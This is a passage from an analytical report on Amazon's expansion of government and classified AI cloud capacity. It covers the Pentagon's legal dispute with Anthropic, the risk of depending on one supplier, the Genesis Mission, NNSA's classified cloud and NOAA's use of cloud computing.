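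On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority read the second law, which is broader, to cover the risk that "any person", whatever their motive, might manipulate a product so that it stops working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts, and that a supplier does not commit one by openly enforcing the limits in its contract.

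Anthropic can't reach, change or switch off a model once it is running on the department's systems, which the California court treated as undisputed. The appeals court answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. An air gap protects a model already inside a classified region, but an agency that wants a better version of Claude has to get it from Anthropic.

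The surviving designation restricts the use of Claude by the military, and by its contractors on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It does not cover civilian agencies or, by the same reasoning, the CIA, which is outside the Defense Department. The NSA is part of the department. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), and the court has apparently not yet responded. Curi's *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

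AWS kept Claude in GovCloud for customers who were allowed to use it, and in July 2026 it published instructions for using Claude Opus 4.8 there. A contractor could run the model in GovCloud for a civilian agency but not for the Pentagon. Claude's availability in the Secret and Top Secret Regions is much less clear. The department's 180 days ran out in early September, but there is no public confirmation that its offices have removed Claude, and AWS has not said whether intelligence agencies outside the department can still use it in those regions.

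Amazon can offer the military other models, so the expansion does not depend on Claude. But the restriction could affect which chips Amazon installs. Anthropic is one of the biggest users of Amazon's Trainium chips, so Claude is an obvious model to run on them in a classified data center. Without Claude, Amazon may have a harder time persuading the military to choose Trainium over NVIDIA's chips.

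### Dependence on one supplier

A program built around AWS's databases, permissions and AI tools is hard to move. To leave, an agency would have to rewrite parts of the program, transfer the data and get security approval for the new system. The credits could deepen this dependence because they reward agencies for moving to AWS but end in 2030, when the programs will still be running and the agencies will have to pay full price. AWS is also the only supplier on the NSA contract.

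The Pentagon has already had a dispute over relying on one company. In 2021, after years of lawsuits, it canceled JEDI, a $10 billion cloud contract it had awarded to Microsoft alone, and replaced it with JWCC, which has four suppliers. The Department of the Navy has since placed JWCC orders with all four. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that JWCC's successor would add more providers and tools for managing several clouds, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Says JWCC Next Will Improve Cloud Oversight*. The UCM Core solicitation also requires suppliers to let customers move data and applications out in standard formats.

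This is a good answer to the worry that the government will have nobody else to buy from. It helps less with a program already on AWS. Standard formats make the data easier to move, but the agency still has to replace any AWS services the program relies on.

Amazon lists "rigid vendor lock-in" among the problems that the credits would help agencies overcome, along with the cost of hardware and power. Renting does make it easier to change hardware, because an agency that buys servers is stuck with them for years, while one that rents can switch to newer chips when AWS installs them. But the agency then depends on AWS to install them, and if it adapts its software to Trainium, it also ties itself to a chip that needs Amazon's own tools.

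The expansion could make AWS harder to avoid, even for agencies with several contracts to choose from. If Amazon builds much more classified AI capacity than its rivals, only AWS may have room for an agency's very large jobs. The cloud companies don't publish their classified capacity, so outsiders can't tell how close AWS is to that position.

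## Energy laboratories, civilian agencies and the federal push to adopt AI

Amazon also plans to offer the new capacity to civilian agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories. The Trump administration is pressing both to use more AI, mainly through the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Genesis Mission, which it launched on the day Amazon announced its investment. Neither policy sets aside money for renting commercial cloud capacity.

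### What the AI Action Plan asks of agencies

Amazon cited the AI Action Plan in its announcement. The plan's text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that agencies give every employee whose work could benefit access to a frontier language model and training in how to use it. It also recommends that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, set up a "procurement toolbox" that lets any agency choose among several models.

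The plan's recommendations closest to Amazon's pledge concern national security. They call for agencies to adopt more classified computing for AI, and for the Defense Department to sign agreements that give it priority access to cloud providers' computers in a national emergency. Amazon's expansion of its Secret and Top Secret Regions would fit both. But the plan has no budget of its own, so agencies that follow it have to use money Congress has already appropriated or ask for more.

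Agencies can follow some of the advice without renting anything. In August 2025 the General Services Administration launched USAi, a website where agencies can try chatbots, code generation and document summaries for free.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the mission's goal as using AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), requires the Energy Department to build a shared computing platform for science. The platform is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with "secure cloud-based AI computing environments", scientific datasets, and AI models and agents. Other participating agencies must use it for research on an agreed list of national problems.

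The department had 90 days to list the computing it could draw on, including cloud systems and whatever industry partners could provide. It had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one problem. The order therefore makes cloud computing part of the program, but it does not specify a provider or an amount, and the work depends on available appropriations.

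In December 2025, AWS wrote that what it was building would help "to meet the mission's aggressive 270-day timeline", but the $50 billion expansion was very unlikely to be ready in time.

Funding for Genesis has grown since then. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments from more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Energy Department selected its first 278 projects that month, according to Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026). The American Institute of Physics put the department's contribution to the research awards at over $250 million, or roughly $900,000 a project, which presumably has to cover salaries and equipment as well as computing. If the teams spent the whole $250 million on AWS, it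 would equal about 0.5 percent of Amazon's pledge of up to $50 billion.

Companies are giving Genesis a lot of free computing. In July the Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in support from its partners. Google offered $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits, and Microsoft offered $40 million in Azure credits over three years, plus $20 million in engineering and other help. In October 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from NVIDIA, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) also names Anthropic and Google. AWS may be among the other six. These gifts are awkward for Amazon because a researcher with free Azure credits has less reason to pay for AWS and may stay with Azure when the credits run out.

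The Energy Department's science budget is under strain too. Zhang writes that Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, has had to rebut reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If Congress doesn't increase the science budget, more spending on AI computing will leave less for other research.

### Energy Department work already on AWS

Idaho National Laboratory, the department's main center for nuclear energy research, has worked with AWS on AI tools since July 2025. They have built what AWS calls an "initial prototype" of a reactor design platform, in which AI agents help engineers with analysis and simulation. The lab's director, John Wagner, said in the AWS post that staff were already using these agents by the end of 2025, and he predicted that the tools would cut design cycles from years to months.

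By June 2026 the two were also developing a digital twin of a small modular reactor. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine that engineers can use to test changes before trying them on the real one. Amazon wrote then that the laboratory was using AWS technology to shorten design cycles, but did not say how much time it had saved. It also said that scientists across the national laboratories were getting access to "Amazon silicon" and frontier models, but not whether "silicon" meant Trainium or Amazon's ordinary processors, or which regions the scientists were using.

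The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, went further on 30 June 2026, when it announced a cloud on AWS for Secret/Restricted Data (NNSA 2026). Restricted Data is a separate legal category that covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of the material in them. NNSA says this is the first cloud environment with "enterprise authorization" for such data, which presumably means one approval covers all its laboratories and plants.

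NNSA says the cloud is already used for engineering, simulation and data analysis, and that it gives the sites that design and produce weapons a shared set of tools. Its AI work for the Genesis Mission had not yet started at the time of the announcement. NNSA did not disclose the cloud's size or cost, or link the cloud to the $50 billion expansion.

For 30 years, NNSA was a leading customer for supercomputers because it modeled thermonuclear explosions, but private companies now far outspend the government on AI. The agency's head, Brandon Williams, said at AWS's Washington conference that it wants a commercial cloud because an agency with "a five- to seven-year procurement cycle" could not keep up, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026). This is probably the best argument for renting, since an AI chip ordered at the start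 of such a cycle would be several generations old by the end.

NNSA hasn't committed to AWS alone, though. According to Sandia Lab News (2025), a team at Sandia National Laboratories had already set up Microsoft's Azure Secret cloud on the agency's classified network. NNSA is also still buying its own supercomputers. It lists two new systems that Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, one of which is presumably the Mission machine at Los Alamos.

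### Credits for civilian agencies

In August 2025, three months before the pledge, GSA announced an agreement under which AWS would give federal civilian agencies up to $1 billion in credits by 31 December 2028. The credits can reduce an agency's bill for AWS's core services, help pay for modernizing old systems, or cover training. To get them, an agency signs a program agreement with AWS or one of its partners. GSA calls the $1 billion "savings", but an agency saves only if it would otherwise have paid AWS's full price, and one that moves to AWS because of the credits may end up spending more than before.

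In June 2026 AWS opened the program to independent software vendors, which sell finished software, and left the $1 billion ceiling unchanged. According to Channel Insider's *AWS Adds ISVs to OneGov as Federal Cloud Push Grows* (2026), this should make it easier for agencies to buy software that already runs on AWS. Many civilian agencies have few programmers and buy most of their software ready-made, so AWS may reach them more easily through vendors of products such as case-management software than by selling them servers.

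Over the life of the agreement, the credits average a little under $300 million a year for all civilian agencies combined, slightly more than AWS is offering the intelligence agencies.

### More models in GovCloud

Civilian agencies mostly need GovCloud, and the choice of AI models there grew quickly during 2026.

| When | Change on Bedrock in GovCloud |
|---|---|
| Before late May 2026 | Models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta |
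| Late May | Seven models from OpenAI and NVIDIA added |
| Late June | All seven authorized at FedRAMP High and IL4/5; Claude Opus 4.8 added |
| August | More than 20 models in total, now including Google's and xAI's |

High is the strictest FedRAMP level, for unclassified data whose loss or exposure could do severe harm. Making a model available and getting it authorized are separate steps. AWS offered GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most capable model on the May list, some weeks before it could announce the approval, which an agency with sensitive data would normally have had to wait for. When AWS added Claude Opus 4.8 in June, it described the model as available but did not list it among the newly authorized models.

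Agencies can get a wider choice of models without new buildings, but they could need more buildings if they move from trying the models to running them all day.

### Weather forecasts on dedicated machines and in the cloud

The National Weather Service has steady work that suits its own supercomputers and occasional work that might suit a cloud. David Michaud, who manages its supercomputing, described both kinds of work at AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2025. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* contains a machine-generated transcript of the session, which may have small errors.

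Michaud said the service runs its forecasts on two supercomputers, one in the east of the country and one in the west, each with a speed of about 14 petaflops (14 million billion operations a second). Its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), gave a similar figure of 14.5 petaflops after an upgrade in 2023. A contractor owns and operates the machines but dedicates them to NOAA's forecasts, so they are more like machines NOAA owned than like a cloud.

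About 80 models run on these computers on a fixed schedule and produce 14 million maps, data files and other products a day. If one machine fails, the service can move everything to the other within ten minutes. The global forecast uses about 25,000 processor cores for an hour and a half. For work like this, which keeps a machine busy day and night, renting usually costs more than owning, because cloud prices also cover the provider's profit and the hours when nobody rents its servers.

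Other work comes in bursts. The service reserves capacity for up to 12 hurricane forecasts at a time, four times a day, and can't use that capacity to expand its regular forecasts. Its developers also occasionally need to run 30 years of past weather through a new model, which is a huge job. On dedicated machines, they have to set aside other work or find money for more hardware, which Michaud said might take six to eight months to get running. With a cloud, they could rent thousands of cores only while the job runs.

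Hurricane modeling is less suited to the cloud than it seems. Michaud said the computers must be ready the moment a storm needs modeling. AWS would therefore have to reserve servers for the Weather Service all season, and would presumably charge for them even if no storm came.

NOAA's researchers, who can tolerate more delay, already use AWS. For a couple of hurricane seasons, they ran a hurricane model there twice a day in 21 slightly different versions, using 19 servers for each (399 in total), to show how uncertain the forecast was. The AWS engineer who presented this work said another NOAA model had run 15% faster on AWS than on NOAA's own machines and given 25% better value for money. That comparison comes from the company selling the service and covers research runs, not the round-the-clock forecasts.

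Using AI could matter much more than the choice between owning and renting computers. The Weather Service has adapted GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, using its own global forecasting system. Michaud said the AI version produces a 16-day forecast in seven minutes on a handful of NVIDIA H100 GPUs. When NOAA put the model into service later that month, it gave a time of about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing that the physical model needs. The times may differ because of the hardware, or because NOAA counted more of the steps around the run, but either would be a large saving.

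This is partly bad news for Amazon, since an agency that can make its daily forecast on a few GPUs doesn't need a giant data center. But Michaud said the service still needs "significant resources" to run physical models over decades of past weather and produce the AI model's training data. It also has to check each new version carefully. Before changing a hurricane model, for example, it might test the new version on 90 to 100 past storms. Large, occasional jobs like these suit rented computing, though much of the work needs ordinary processors or high-precision chips rather than Trainium. And because weather forecasts are public, NOAA could probably do a good part of the work in AWS's commercial regions, without using the government expansion.

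### Whether agencies will fill the capacity

Everyday office work with AI won't use 1.3 gigawatts, which is enough to power roughly one NVIDIA B200 for every three or four federal civilian employees. A single GPU can serve many chatbot users at once. To use the full capacity, agencies would have to train large models, run big simulations or keep many AI agents working for hours at a time. They may well do this eventually, but only the laboratories and the national security agencies look likely to do it on a large scale soon.

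Agency budgets are the main constraint. Amazon's $50 billion comes to $5 billion a year if spread over ten years, which is longer than most AI chips stay competitive, and that is before Amazon pays for electricity or staff. Civilian agencies spend roughly $75 billion a year on all their IT, much of it on keeping old systems running. The credits lower the price of moving to AWS but don't add to an agency's budget.

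Security approval also slows agencies down. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) calls the authorization process "time-consuming and expensive" and one of the biggest hurdles to federal use of AI. In 2026, AWS got seven models approved about a month after releasing them in GovCloud, which is encouraging. But an agency still has to approve its own system built on a model, which takes staff who understand both AI and the security rules. The AI Action Plan's proposal to move AI specialists temporarily between agencies suggests there aren't enough of them. AWS can help with training and engineers, but it can't approve a system on an agency's behalf.

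The laboratories, which could use the most computing, also have the best alternatives to AWS. The Energy Department is getting its Solstice supercomputer, and NNSA has new machines on the way. A laboratory with a supercomputer on site will probably rent from AWS mainly for overflow, newer chips, or work that several sites have to share, as NNSA is doing with its weapons data.

On this evidence, Amazon is building well ahead of any demand that agencies have shown in public, though it may have good reason to. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *AWS to invest $50 billion for US govt HPC, AI infrastructure* (2025), said AWS has the largest share of government business among cloud providers and so has "practically the most to lose". He argued that supercomputing could disrupt cloud companies' relationships with their customers, which forces AWS to invest in it. For instance,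 an agency that went to Microsoft or Oracle for AI computing might also move its databases and ordinary programs there to keep them close to the AI. Mueller gave no market figures, but Microsoft's classified cloud at NNSA and Oracle's part in Solstice show that AWS has real competition. If Mueller is right, the expansion could pay off for Amazon even if some of the new capacity went unrented for years, as long as AWS kept its existing customers.
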